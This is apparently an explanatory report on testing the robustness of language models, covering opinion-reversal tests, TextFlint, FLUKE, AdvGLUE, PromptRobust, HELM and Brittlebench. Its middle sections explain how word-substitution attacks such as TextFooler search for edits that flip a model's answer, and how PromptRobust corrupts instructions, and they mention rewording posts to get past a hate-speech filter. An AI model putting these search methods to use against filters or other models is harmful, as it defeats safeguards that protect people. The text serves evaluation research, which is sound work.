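| Reverse the target | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries. | negative |
| Reverse the other opinion | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries. | positive |
| Add opposite opinions | Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever! | positive |

The program of Xing and colleagues reverses an opinion by replacing the opinion word with an antonym that is the same part of speech. If it finds none, it adds "not". It then adjusts the conjunction, for example by changing "and" to "but". When it changes the non-target opinions, it reverses those that agree with the target opinion and exaggerates those that already disagree, so "poor" service becomes "extremely poor".

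Ordinary test reviews rarely show whether a model has matched an opinion to the right target. In 79.6% of the test items in the most widely used restaurant dataset, all the opinions in the review had the same sentiment. A model could get most of those right by judging the overall tone and ignoring the target. On the 122 items where the opinion of the target differed from all the others, the best model's accuracy was 63.93%, compared with 86.70% on the whole test set.

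Gui and colleagues tested ten models on reviews from the same dataset. They used 847 reviews for the test that reverses the opinion of the target and 582 for the test that reverses the other opinions, so the starting accuracies differ slightly. The LSTM in this table is an older kind of network that processes a text word by word.

| Model | Target reversed | Other opinions reversed |
|---|---|---|
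| LSTM | 84.42 → 19.30 | 85.91 → 73.42 |
| BERT | 90.44 → 37.17 | 90.55 → 52.46 |
| BERT with the target as extra input | 90.32 → 62.59 | 91.41 → 57.04 |
| Average of all ten | 86.83 → 31.16 | 87.78 → 67.73 |

Reversing the target is a directional test, so it can detect over-stability, which a typo test cannot. A program that answered "positive" to every review would get almost every reversed review wrong, because most of the originals were positive. The LSTM's 19.30% is well below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels, so it was probably still giving its original answers.

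Reversing the other opinions is an invariance test, since the review's opinion of the burgers stays the same. It demands more than a typo test because the model has to ignore a strong opinion about something else. BERT did badly on both tests, which suggests that it often judged the tone of the whole review.

The two tests should also be used together, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Gui and colleagues retrained the ten models with edited reviews and report that average accuracy on reversed targets rose from 29.99% to 44.97%. MGAN gained the most, going from 14.99% to 76.26%. But on reviews with added opposite opinions, where the correct answer stays the same, MGAN fell to 16.76%. BERT showed the opposite pattern after retraining, scoring 16.76% on reversed targets and 76.26% on added opinions.

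These are the scores of programs that give the same answer to every review. A program that always answers "positive" and is right 76.26% of the time has a precision of 0.7626 for that label (the share of its "positive" answers that are right) and a recall of 1 (the share of positive reviews it identifies). Its F1 for "positive" is then 2 × 0.7626 × 1 / (0.7626 + 1) = 0.865. Its F1 for "negative" and "neutral" is zero, so the average over the three labels is 0.288, which matches the 28.84 out of 100 that Gui and colleagues report for BERT. The retraining seems to have made BERT answer "positive" and MGAN answer "negative" whatever the review. Anyone who looked only at the reversed targets would have concluded that retraining worked best on MGAN.

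### Whether the labels stay correct

The TextFlint team made 6,903 edited datasets from 24 existing ones and ran more than 67,000 evaluations on 95 models. Almost every model did markedly worse on edited text. Testing this many models and datasets shows how widespread the problem is, but it doesn't correct for faulty edits, because a rule that makes labels wrong will do so in every dataset it is applied to.

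Wang and colleagues therefore asked three native speakers to rate 100 pairs of original and edited texts for each type of edit. The raters scored each text from 1 to 5 for grammaticality (whether it follows the rules of grammar) and plausibility (whether it is natural, logical and something a native speaker might write). They report that average grammaticality fell from 3.947 for the original texts to 3.825 for the edited ones, and average plausibility from 3.847 to 3.792. The largest drop in grammaticality was 1.03 points, for simulated scanning errors in reviews.

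These ratings show that most of the edited text is about as readable as the original, but not that the labels are still correct, because raters judged only plausibility and grammaticality. "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" reads equally well whether its label is "positive" or "negative". In the review data, antonym swaps lowered grammaticality less (from 4.01 to 3.77) than typos did (from 3.89 to 3.17), even though an antonym is far more likely to change the correct answer. Another TextFlint edit turns "I love NLP" into "I don't hate NLP" and keeps the label. Readers could find the new sentence plausible and grammatical and still call it neutral.

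Xing and colleagues did check the labels, by having two native speakers judge whether each opinion in their test set had the intended direction. The speakers accepted 93.93% of the laptop reviews and 95.24% of the restaurant reviews, and annotators corrected the rest by hand. The restaurant set seems to include the 1,120 original reviews, so the 168 rejected ones are about 7% of the 2,410 new reviews. A similar error rate in TextFlint's reviews would explain about seven points of the 55.67-point drop on reversed targets. That result holds, but smaller drops on tasks where nobody checked the labels are harder to interpret.

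Automatic reversal has its own typical mistakes. In an example from Rafiuddin and colleagues, "The trackpad is nice and smooth" becomes "The trackpad is poor and smooth", which gives no clear verdict on the trackpad. They propose a filter that accepts an edit only if the opinion about the target flips, the other opinions stay the same, and the sentence remains fluent and free of contradictions. But the filter uses a sentiment classifier to decide whether an opinion has flipped, so it will reject good edits that the classifier misreads, and those may be the ones most worth testing.

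### FLUKE: edits that people relabel

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) also bases its edits on linguistic categories, from spelling to style and dialect, but it has people check the edits. GPT-4o wrote the edits for 17 tests, with about 100 edited items per test and task. For four of the six tasks, paid annotators first checked that each edit made the intended change and read naturally. They kept 93% of the rewrites into casual English but only 50% of the edits that replaced a simple word with one built from a prefix or suffix.

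Annotators then labelled the edited text without seeing the original label, and the researchers dropped items with no clear answer. Negation changed the sentiment label in only 53% of cases, so software that flipped the label after every negation would have mislabelled nearly half of the items. The figure is probably this low partly because FLUKE's negations include "seldom" and "not unafraid" as well as a plain "not". For the other two tasks, school mathematics and following instructions, the researchers did the checking themselves and skipped the first step.

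Otmakhova and colleagues score a model by how often an edit changes whether its answer is correct, in either direction. If an edit breaks *b* answers and repairs *r* out of *n*, the score is 100 × (*b* + *r*)/*n*, so repairs add to it instead of cancelling the damage as they do in the accuracy drop. They tested BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on four tasks, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 on all six. None of these models is current. Averaging their results with equal weight for each task gives these scores:

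| Edit | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Spelling | 4.0 |
| Punctuation | 4.2 |
| Capital letters | 6.0 |
| Synonyms and similar word swaps | 6.0 |
| Casual style | 8.7 |
| Singlish, a Singaporean dialect | 9.6 |
| Active to passive voice | 10.0 |
| Negation | 19.5 |

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that natural, valid edits reveal failures more often on average than corrupted text does. The table supports this, but less strongly than their summary does. The summary gives changes to capital letters a score of only 2.7, but it appears to leave out three tasks for this edit, including the two where capitals matter most.

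The paper names two exceptions, name-finding and the instruction task. Capital letters help a model to recognise names, and changing them had a larger effect on name-finding (11.5) than casual style did (8.8). In the instruction task, models confused the altered capitals with instructions about capitals. Some natural edits also did little damage. Replacing a simple word with a compound, or with a word that has a prefix or suffix, had an effect of about 4, no more than misspelling did.

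The comparison also doesn't separate how natural an edit is from how much it changes. A spelling edit alters a letter or two, while a rewrite into Singlish can change the whole sentence. Negation often changes the correct answer. In one mathematics problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a sports team. The question is how many students are not on the team. The answer is 17, but it becomes 7 if those fractions are *not* on the team. On this task negation scored 12.8 and spelling 0.8, and the researchers think the models were partly repeating memorised solutions.

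Larger models handled misspelling much better than negation. On the mathematics problems, the spelling score fell from 10 for the smallest version of Llama 3.1 to 2 for the largest, but the negation score fell only from 22 to 18.

The results for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are harder to interpret. DeepSeek R1 scored 13.0 on name-finding, about twice as high as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Llama 3.1. But the researchers ran R1 and GPT-5 with random variation in their answers, and ran the other three models at a setting that removes most of it. This variation probably raises R1's score, because answers that change from wrong to right count as much as answers that change from right to wrong.

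## AdvGLUE and PromptRobust: benchmarks made from attacks

FLUKE and most of TextFlint edit a question without regard to the model that will answer it. An adversarial attack tries one edit after another on a particular model and keeps one that makes it fail. AdvGLUE (2021) and PromptRobust (2023) are benchmarks made largely from such attacks. Some of the performance drops they report are very large, partly because the models were fragile and partly because attacks select for the edits a model handles worst.

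### How a word-substitution attack works

TextFooler, from 2019, is a typical attack. It starts with a text that the model classifies correctly and ranks the words by influence, commonly by hiding each word in turn and measuring how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls. It then looks up replacements for the most influential word, usually words whose vectors lie close to that of the original. It discards any replacement if the two words or the two sentences are not similar enough, and tries the rest on the model. If one of them changes the model's answer, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the replacement that lowered the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

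Swapping one word can change a model's prediction. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." BERT correctly labelled it negative, but switched to positive when an attack changed "film" to "films".

Morris and colleagues divide an attack into a goal, a set of limits and a search method. In the earlier notation, the attack starts with an input x that the model gets right, so f(x) = O(x), and searches for an x′ with f(x′) ≠ O(x) that satisfies every limit C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′). The limits are meant to keep the correct answer the same, so that O(x′) = O(x). No program can check this directly, so attacks rely on similarity scores, which fail in the same ways as TextFlint's validators.

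Separating the search from the limits also helps when comparing attacks. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than an older attack, GeneticAttack, but its advantage came from looser limits. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same limits, GeneticAttack's did slightly better, succeeding on 95.0% of film reviews against 91.1%. TextFooler's search, though, needed only about 77 queries to the model per review, compared with 3,226 for GeneticAttack's.

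### Average and worst case

A benchmark of fixed edits and an attack differ in four ways that affect how to read the score:

| | Fixed edits | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Does the edit depend on a model's output? | No | Yes |
| Which edited items count? | All of them | Those that made a model fail |
| What does the score estimate? | Average accuracy under that type of edit | Accuracy under the worst edit found |
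| What happens to validity? | A bad rule spoils some items, whatever the model does | The search tends to pick out the spoiled items |

The third difference can be very large. If each edit has a 2% chance of making the model fail, independently of the others, one random edit per item breaks 2% of the items. An attack that can try *k* edits on each item, and needs only one to work, breaks a share of 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is 18% for ten tries and 87% for a hundred. The model is equally fragile in all three cases.

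Real failures are not independent, because some items are much easier to break than others. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, tested RoBERTa on film reviews with light typos, using at least 100 edited versions of each review. RoBERTa scored 95.3% on the original reviews and averaged 90.1% on the edited versions, but it got every version right for only 35.5% of the reviews. If each version had failed independently 9.9% of the time, RoBERTa would have got every version right for hardly any reviews. So the failures cluster, and the arithmetic above exaggerates the effect of searching. Still, RoBERTa's score drops about 5 points when averaged over the edited versions and about 60 when a review counts only if every version is right.

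The typos in that test followed a fixed rule. When Chen and colleagues used the model's confidence to choose which words to misspell, average accuracy fell further, to 71.7%, but the worst-case score rose to 66.3%. They suggest that a guided attack keeps changing the same few influential words and so covers fewer possibilities. An attack therefore only approximates the worst case, and a model that withstands one may still fail under a wider search.

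### How searching strains validity

An attack search favors any edit that changes the model's answer, and changing the meaning of the text is an easy way to do that. For example, a review might have 100 possible word swaps, of which 95 are harmless and 5 reverse the correct answer. A good model wrongly changes its answer on 2% of the harmless swaps, or about two, and correctly changes it on the other five. All seven would be counted as successful attacks, even though five are faulty edits that the model handled correctly. As models improve, faulty edits make up a larger share of the apparent successes.

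Morris and colleagues found many edits that changed the meaning of the text. For example, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which counted as a success because BERT changed its label from positive to negative. The researchers asked people to rate whether edits had kept the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below 4 ("agree").

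They then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its limits. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. They had chosen the two thresholds by asking people which edits kept the meaning. The average rating rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate against BERT collapsed:

| Dataset | Original limits | Stricter limits |
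|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing it raised the success rate back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker made almost no difference.

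The right-hand column may understate BERT's real failure rate, because strict limits also throw out good edits. A fair paraphrase may score below 0.98, so the search has far fewer edits to choose from. Morris and colleagues say only that models are "relatively robust" to current synonym attacks once the edits have to preserve meaning and grammar. But most of the original success rate clearly depended on loose limits, so readers need to know an attack's limits to interpret its success rate.

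### AdvGLUE: attacks checked by people

GLUE is a collection of language tasks that was the standard test for models like BERT. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a harder version of five of those tasks. They are sentiment analysis, spotting duplicate questions, and three tasks that ask whether one text follows from another or answers a question. Wang and colleagues wanted a benchmark with trustworthy labels, which they thought toolkits such as TextFlint could not guarantee.

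AdvGLUE uses 14 methods, which it describes as attacks. Five change words, for example by adding typos or swapping in near-synonyms. Another five change whole sentences by rephrasing them or adding distractions such as "and true is true". The last four are sets of items written by people or generated from human-written templates, including CheckList's tests of negation and change over time.

To run the automatic attacks, the researchers needed models to attack. They used three: BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models working together. These were surrogates, standing in for whatever models people might test later. The attacks produced a large number of edited items, which then went through three filters:

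- An item had to transfer, meaning that an edit found by attacking one surrogate also had to fool the other two.
- An item with changed words could have no more than 15% of its words changed. For rephrased sentences, the researchers kept the ones that an automatic similarity score rated closest to the original.
- Five paid annotators then labelled each remaining item. The researchers kept it only if at least four agreed and the majority chose the original label.

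Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators as well. Their own breakdown gives a different picture. For the five attacks that change words, these are the average shares of examples that each step removed, in percent:

| Task | Did not transfer | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Majority chose another label | Kept |
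|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MultiNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

Most of the lost examples were dropped before anyone read them. An edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be valid, but it was dropped because the researchers wanted weaknesses that several models share. The human rejection rate is a better measure of validity. Annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they read, depending on the task. Even this rate somewhat overstates the damage done by the attacks, because the annotators' majority vote matched the official label on only 85% of unedited MultiNLI items, so at least 15% of those items would have failed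 the same filter.

Some strange items passed the filters, including the question "What people who you've never met have infected your life the most?", where the original had "influenced". AdvGLUE still labels it a duplicate of a question about who has had the greatest influence on your life. Annotators presumably guessed the intended word. Wang and colleagues did not filter the distraction items or those written by people, because they considered them valid by definition or already checked. These make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test items, or about 35%.

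The scores were very low. Each model had trained on the ordinary GLUE data:

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |

ELECTRA had the best score on GLUE and the second worst on AdvGLUE. On RTE, which has two possible answers, it got only 23% right, when guessing would give about 50%. This below-chance score reflects how the researchers selected the items. They kept edits that had already made three similar models answer wrongly, and these edits often had the same effect on ELECTRA. Since ELECTRA was not one of those three models, this is good evidence that the models shared weaknesses. ELECTRA must fail far less often on ordinary edited text than on these selected items.

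About 15% of the AdvGLUE items come from four human-made sets rather than from edits of GLUE questions, so the difference between the two columns isn't quite an accuracy drop either. These sets were among the hardest. DeBERTa scored 74.9% on the items with typos, but 45.1% on CheckList's items and 22.8% on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model. A typical CheckList item is "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying", which models took as negative. Even in a benchmark designed around attacks, the questions that test meaning were harder than those with misspellings picked by a search.

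Wang and colleagues also report average human accuracy of between 85% and 92%, depending on the task. This is a poor guide to how people would do on the raw attacks, because of how they calculated it. They compared one annotator's answer with the majority answer of a group of five that included that annotator, and they used only items where at least four of the five had agreed. The expected result therefore could not be lower than 80%.

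AdvGLUE tests every model on the same saved items, which makes comparisons fairer than running a new attack on each model. But the items are the worst cases for BERT and RoBERTa, and a newer model's worst cases may be different.

### PromptRobust: attacks on the instruction

Someone who uses a chat model to sort reviews writes one instruction, such as "Classify this text as positive or negative", and sends it with every review. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacks the instruction and leaves the reviews unchanged. One damaged instruction can spoil the answers to a whole dataset. The benchmark was first called PromptBench, which is now the name of a software library. *PromptBench* (2023), the paper on that library, lists the same seven attacks among the library's features.

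If P is the instruction, δ the edit, x a question and y its correct answer, the attack looks for the δ that maximises Σ L(f([P + δ, x]), y), the model's total error over the dataset, within limits on how much P may change. Zhu and colleagues adapted seven existing methods to do this. The table shows what each did to the instruction "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem", along with its average effect over all models and datasets:

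| Attack | Method | Example | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | typos | "instructorr", "answers" | 21% |
| DeepWordBug | typos | "iestructor", "answex" | 17% |
| TextFooler | word swaps | "calculate the address" | 31% |
| BertAttack | word swaps | "calculate the sum" | 33% |
| CheckList | a random string | "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 12% |
| StressTest | an irrelevant phrase | "and false is not true" | 11% |
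| Semantic | translation from another language | "Compute the result of" | 22% |

The loss is relative to the original accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, a drop of 30 points, the loss is 1 − 60/90, or 33%. The average loss from word swaps is 39% in the paper's introduction but 33%, the figure for BertAttack, in its results section.

Zhu and colleagues started with nine models and 13 datasets covering eight tasks, including sentiment analysis, translation and mathematics. They excluded three models that did very badly on unedited instructions. They attacked five of the remaining six directly, producing 4,788 edited instructions. On average, performance fell by 69% for Vicuna, 51% for Llama 2, 18% for ChatGPT, 13% for a version of T5, and 8% for both UL2 and GPT-4. All these models are now several generations old.

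Vicuna averaged only 21% on sentiment with unedited instructions, when guessing between the two labels would score 50%, so it probably often failed to reply with either label. Its huge loss may reflect how loosely it followed instructions more than the effect of typos. GPT-4 was too expensive to attack, so the researchers tested it with the edited instructions that had worked against ChatGPT. Edits that damage one model often fail to damage another. T5 lost 13% to edits found by attacking T5 itself, but only about 3% to edits found by attacking ChatGPT. GPT-4's 8% loss is therefore not comparable with the other models' losses, and the researchers warn that its apparent robustness may come from edits transferring poorly between models.

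Adding three worked examples to the instruction reduced the average loss from about a third to 21%, probably because the examples show the model what to do even when the instruction is garbled.

### Whether the edits resemble user errors

PromptRobust is hard to classify because Zhu and colleagues found their edits with attack algorithms but say the purpose is to simulate plausible user errors, not to attack anyone. They also say that the edits preserve the instruction's meaning, which they call "semantic integrity".

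They checked this by showing five people 100 edited instructions next to the originals, leaving out the two attacks that only add text at the end, and report that at least 85% were acceptable. Some of the judgements are generous. The readers accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with" as equivalent to an instruction to resolve a mathematical question. They also accepted an instruction containing "Lool", "deciRe" and "grammXatically", which is readable but does not look like normal typing. They rejected one that told the model to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'". Excluding the rejected instructions only lowered BertAttack's average loss from 33% to 31%, so obviously bad edits do not explain the losses.

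The check covered meaning, though, and nobody tested whether users make these mistakes. Even if every edit were a believable slip, the search would still make the selection unrealistic. It took about 100 passes through the dataset on average to find one damaging instruction, whereas a person who mistypes an instruction makes one of many possible typos at random rather than the most harmful one. PromptRobust gives reasonable evidence that a small change to an instruction *can* ruin a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary typo lowers accuracy.

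Zhu and colleagues also combined the two benchmarks by giving GPT-4 questions from AdvGLUE. With unedited instructions, it averaged 81.5% on ordinary GLUE questions and 66.9% on AdvGLUE, a much smaller gap than ELECTRA's. When they also edited the instructions with TextFooler, the average fell to 10.7%, and with BertAttack's edits GPT-4 got every sentiment question wrong. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so a score of zero suggests that GPT-4 had stopped giving either of the permitted labels, perhaps because the edited instruction no longer asked for them clearly.

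### Using attacks for evaluation

Attacks are still useful for testing. Chen and colleagues argue that a saved dataset covers only a limited range of weaknesses, while an attack can keep generating new items. The worst case is also sometimes what matters. If a website uses a model to block hate speech, someone can reword a post until it gets through, so average accuracy on random typos would be a poor guide to how well the filter resists such attempts.

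"Adversarial GLUE" is as critical as Morris and colleagues of how researchers had used attacks. Hired annotators checked examples from three well-known types of attack and judged only 31.5% of the typo-based examples valid, 25.5% of those that swapped in words that fit the context, and 20.0% of those that swapped in synonyms. In one example, BertAttack had changed "I love the way that it took chances" to "I hate the way that it took chances" but kept the label "positive".

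Their alternative, a toolkit named RobTest, has eight kinds of edit, including typos, lookalike characters, synonyms, changes of sentence structure and added distractions. It labels each kind by who is likely to make it, with synonyms assigned to ordinary users, distractions to malicious users, and typos to both. For each kind of edit, RobTest reports both the average and the worst-case score, so readers can use the one that suits their purpose.

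RobTest tests each model at several levels of editing and gives the lightest edits the most weight, because Chen and colleagues found that heavier editing usually made more items invalid. If θ₁, …, θₙ are the scores from the heaviest edits to the lightest, the final score is Vₙ, where V₁ = θ₁ and Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ. With β = 0.5, the lightest edits count for half the final score and the next lightest for a quarter. RoBERTa's worst-case scores for typos ranged from 0.1 at the heaviest level to 35.5 at the lightest, which gives a final score of 21.4.

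The amount of editing predicted human judgements of validity better than grammar errors, fluency or sentence similarity did. This is useful because most attacks rely on sentence similarity. But the weighting only reduces the influence of bad items, and a one-word swap such as "hate" for "love" still counts as a light edit. Chen and colleagues tested RobTest on only two sizes of RoBERTa, mainly as a demonstration.

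Later work still distinguishes malicious edits from ordinary ones. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats deliberate manipulation of prompts separately from unexpected input in real use. Researchers also still use saved attacks. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of language models compressed to save memory, measures how much their accuracy drops on AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE with examples from TextFooler, TextBugger and a third attack. This measurement covers only one set of difficult examples, and a new attack on the compressed model might find examples that reduce its accuracy further.

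A newer approach is to search for new attacks on each model. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) presents MaSTer, which rewrites mathematics problems over several rounds, checking each time that the meaning is the same, until the model gives a wrong answer. Since each model gets its own new problems, it can't have memorised them from its training data. But two models no longer answer the same questions, so a difference between their scores may partly reflect how much searching the software did. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that use a model's internal gradients and found that many robustness tests gave different attacks unequal amounts of computing, which can make a model look safer than it is. A fair comparison between models would at least need the same limits on edits, number of tries and validity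 check.

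## Brittlebench: typos, formatting and paraphrase on recent models

The edits in AdvGLUE and PromptRobust came mostly from searches for the worst case, so those benchmarks are a poor guide to how models cope with ordinary messy text. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) took a different approach in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). They tested 30 models on 16 main tasks and measured robustness alongside accuracy, fairness and several other properties. Instead of training the models on each task, they put up to five solved examples in the prompt.

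Brittlebench leaves out attacks that adapt to the model because they need many queries to each model, which was not feasible in an evaluation of its size. Instead, it applies one mild recipe to the text of each question. The recipe puts everything in lower case, shortens "it is" to "it's", tries to misspell each word with a probability of 10%, and replaces each space with one to three spaces. The misspellings come from Wikipedia's list of common ones, and words that aren't on the list are not misspelled.

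A model's robustness score on a question is its worst result across a fixed set of versions of that question, with no search for harder ones. Accurate models were usually robust too, though Liang and colleagues think this strong correlation partly reflects how they chose to measure robustness. A model that can't answer a question will rarely answer the misspelled version, so the two scores tend to rise together. Some scores still dropped sharply. TNLG v2, a model with 530 billion parameters, had the third-best score on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its robustness score was 38.9%.

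HELM also tested for over-stability on two tasks, using the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. It didn't cover more tasks because there was no general way to write edits that change the answer.

### Fifteen edits in four groups

*Brittlebench*, which a team at Meta developed, applies benign edits to newer models and reports each kind of edit separately. The version of October 2026 has fifteen edits:

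| Group | Edits |
|---|---|
| Word-level | typos; deleted function words such as "of"; merged words; split words; spaces around punctuation; random runs of extra spaces |
| Prompt padding | five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
| Prompt augmentation | a persona for the model; an emotional phrase; a paraphrase that adds explanation |
| Paraphrase | different words; different sentence structure; a free rewrite |

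The typos are much more frequent than HELM's. Each word has a 50% chance of getting one, but the software doesn't change equations. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases.

*Brittlebench* tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results don't show how it performs with more. Both commercial models date from 2025, and the paper has no results for their successors.

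Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests: MMLU (57 school and university subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. In the other two, models write computer code (HumanEval) and solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The team ran HumanEval and GSM8K on only two of the open models.

### Whether the edits keep the answer

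With typos in half of the words, some questions might become impossible to answer. The team counted an edit as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stayed the same and no information needed to find it was lost. They used GPT-5 to check the four riskiest edits, which were typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. For each edit, it checked 100 questions from each of the six multiple-choice benchmarks, or 2,400 in all, and rated 99.8% as keeping all the crucial information. The five failures involved words or symbols that carried the logic of the question. For example, splitting a phrase like "greater than" can obscure a comparison.

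Three experts also labelled 35 questions for each combination of edit and benchmark, and they agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. This suggests that the true share of valid edits is below 99.8%. GPT-5 hardly ever rejected an edit, so most of the disagreements were probably edits that it accepted and a person rejected, which would mean that people accepted roughly 94% of the edits. If a model that normally scores 79% had to guess among four options on the remaining 6%, its accuracy would fall by about three points. That is an upper estimate, since a damaged question often still contains clues, but it isn't negligible compared with the drops that the team reports.

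The paraphrases look safer. Three annotators rated them on a five-point scale, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

### Splitting the variance

The accuracy drop can hide many changed answers, so Brittlebench also reports a brittleness score, the share of the variation in a model's correctness that comes from changes within the same question.

Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers version j of item i correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of item i that it gets right, and p the average of all the pᵢ, which is its overall accuracy. The variance of a set of ones and zeros with average p is p(1 − p), and it splits into two parts:

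p(1 − p) = mean of (pᵢ − p)² + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part equals the mean of pᵢ² minus p², and the second equals p minus the mean of pᵢ². When they are added, the mean of pᵢ² cancels, leaving p − p², which is the total.

The first part, the item part, is large when the model always gets some items right and always gets others wrong. The second, the prompt part, grows when the model gets the same item right in some versions and wrong in others. An item adds nothing to this part if the model is always right or always wrong on it, and adds the most if the model is right half the time. Brittleness is the prompt part divided by the total.

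Suppose a test has three items, and a model gets them right in 100%, 0% and 50% of versions:

| Item | pᵢ | (pᵢ − p)² | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, of which 0.083 is the prompt part, so brittleness is one third. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests a plainer way to report such data, using three kinds of accuracy: the share of questions the model gets right in every wording (family consistency), its average accuracy over the wordings, and the share it gets right in at least one. In the example, these are one third, one half and two thirds.

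Brittleness depends on how hard the test is for the model, as well as on how often its answers change. Suppose two models each have 10 unstable items out of 100, which they get right half the time. If the stronger model always gets the other 90 right, its accuracy is 95% and its total variance is 0.0475, of which 0.025 comes from changes to the prompt, so its brittleness is 53%. If the weaker model always gets 50 right and 40 wrong, the variance from prompt changes is the same, but its total variance is 0.2475, so its brittleness is only 10%. A high brittleness score can therefore mean that the model makes few stable errors.

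The score also counts random variation as an effect of wording, because Brittlebench ran each version only once. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, however the question is worded. Over many versions it will be right about half the time, which adds as much to the prompt part as if the wording had decided every answer. Running each version several times would separate the two cases, because repeated runs of the same version would differ only if chance played a role. The full formula has a third part for this variation between runs, but it can't be estimated from a single run, so the variation is counted in the prompt part.

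For this reason, the team treats the prompt part as an upper bound on the effect of wording. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness, but some may remain in models that run on a company's servers. Chance can have a large effect, as Cho and colleagues found when they repeated failed tests on older models.

### What the edits did

The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most damaging edit in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks:

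| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
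| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Each figure is the largest in its group, so it overstates the effect of a typical edit. Claude's 6.49-point drop comes from the random runs of spaces. Typos lowered its score by 4.28 points and spaces around punctuation by only 0.19, and its average drop over all six word-level edits was 3.2. For GPT-5, typos did the most damage, and the average drop was 5.5. The word-level group also has twice as many edits as any other, which gives it more chances to produce a large maximum.

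The results vary a lot between benchmarks. When the team resampled the six benchmarks to see how far the averages might move, the 95% interval for word-level edits ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. These intervals overlap too much for the table to show that GPT-5 is more fragile than Claude.

Brittlebench's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, comes from the smallest Llama model when its prompt has five quotation marks at each end. Padding hurt the open models much more than the commercial ones, and Claude gained about a point from added spaces or line breaks.

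Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, and the two Llama 3.1 models improved by about two to three points. The team suggests that models may handle freer rewording better than damaged text, or that GPT-4o's rewrites use more standard language and are easier to read than the originals. If the second explanation is right, these paraphrases are a weak test of how models handle the different ways people phrase a question.

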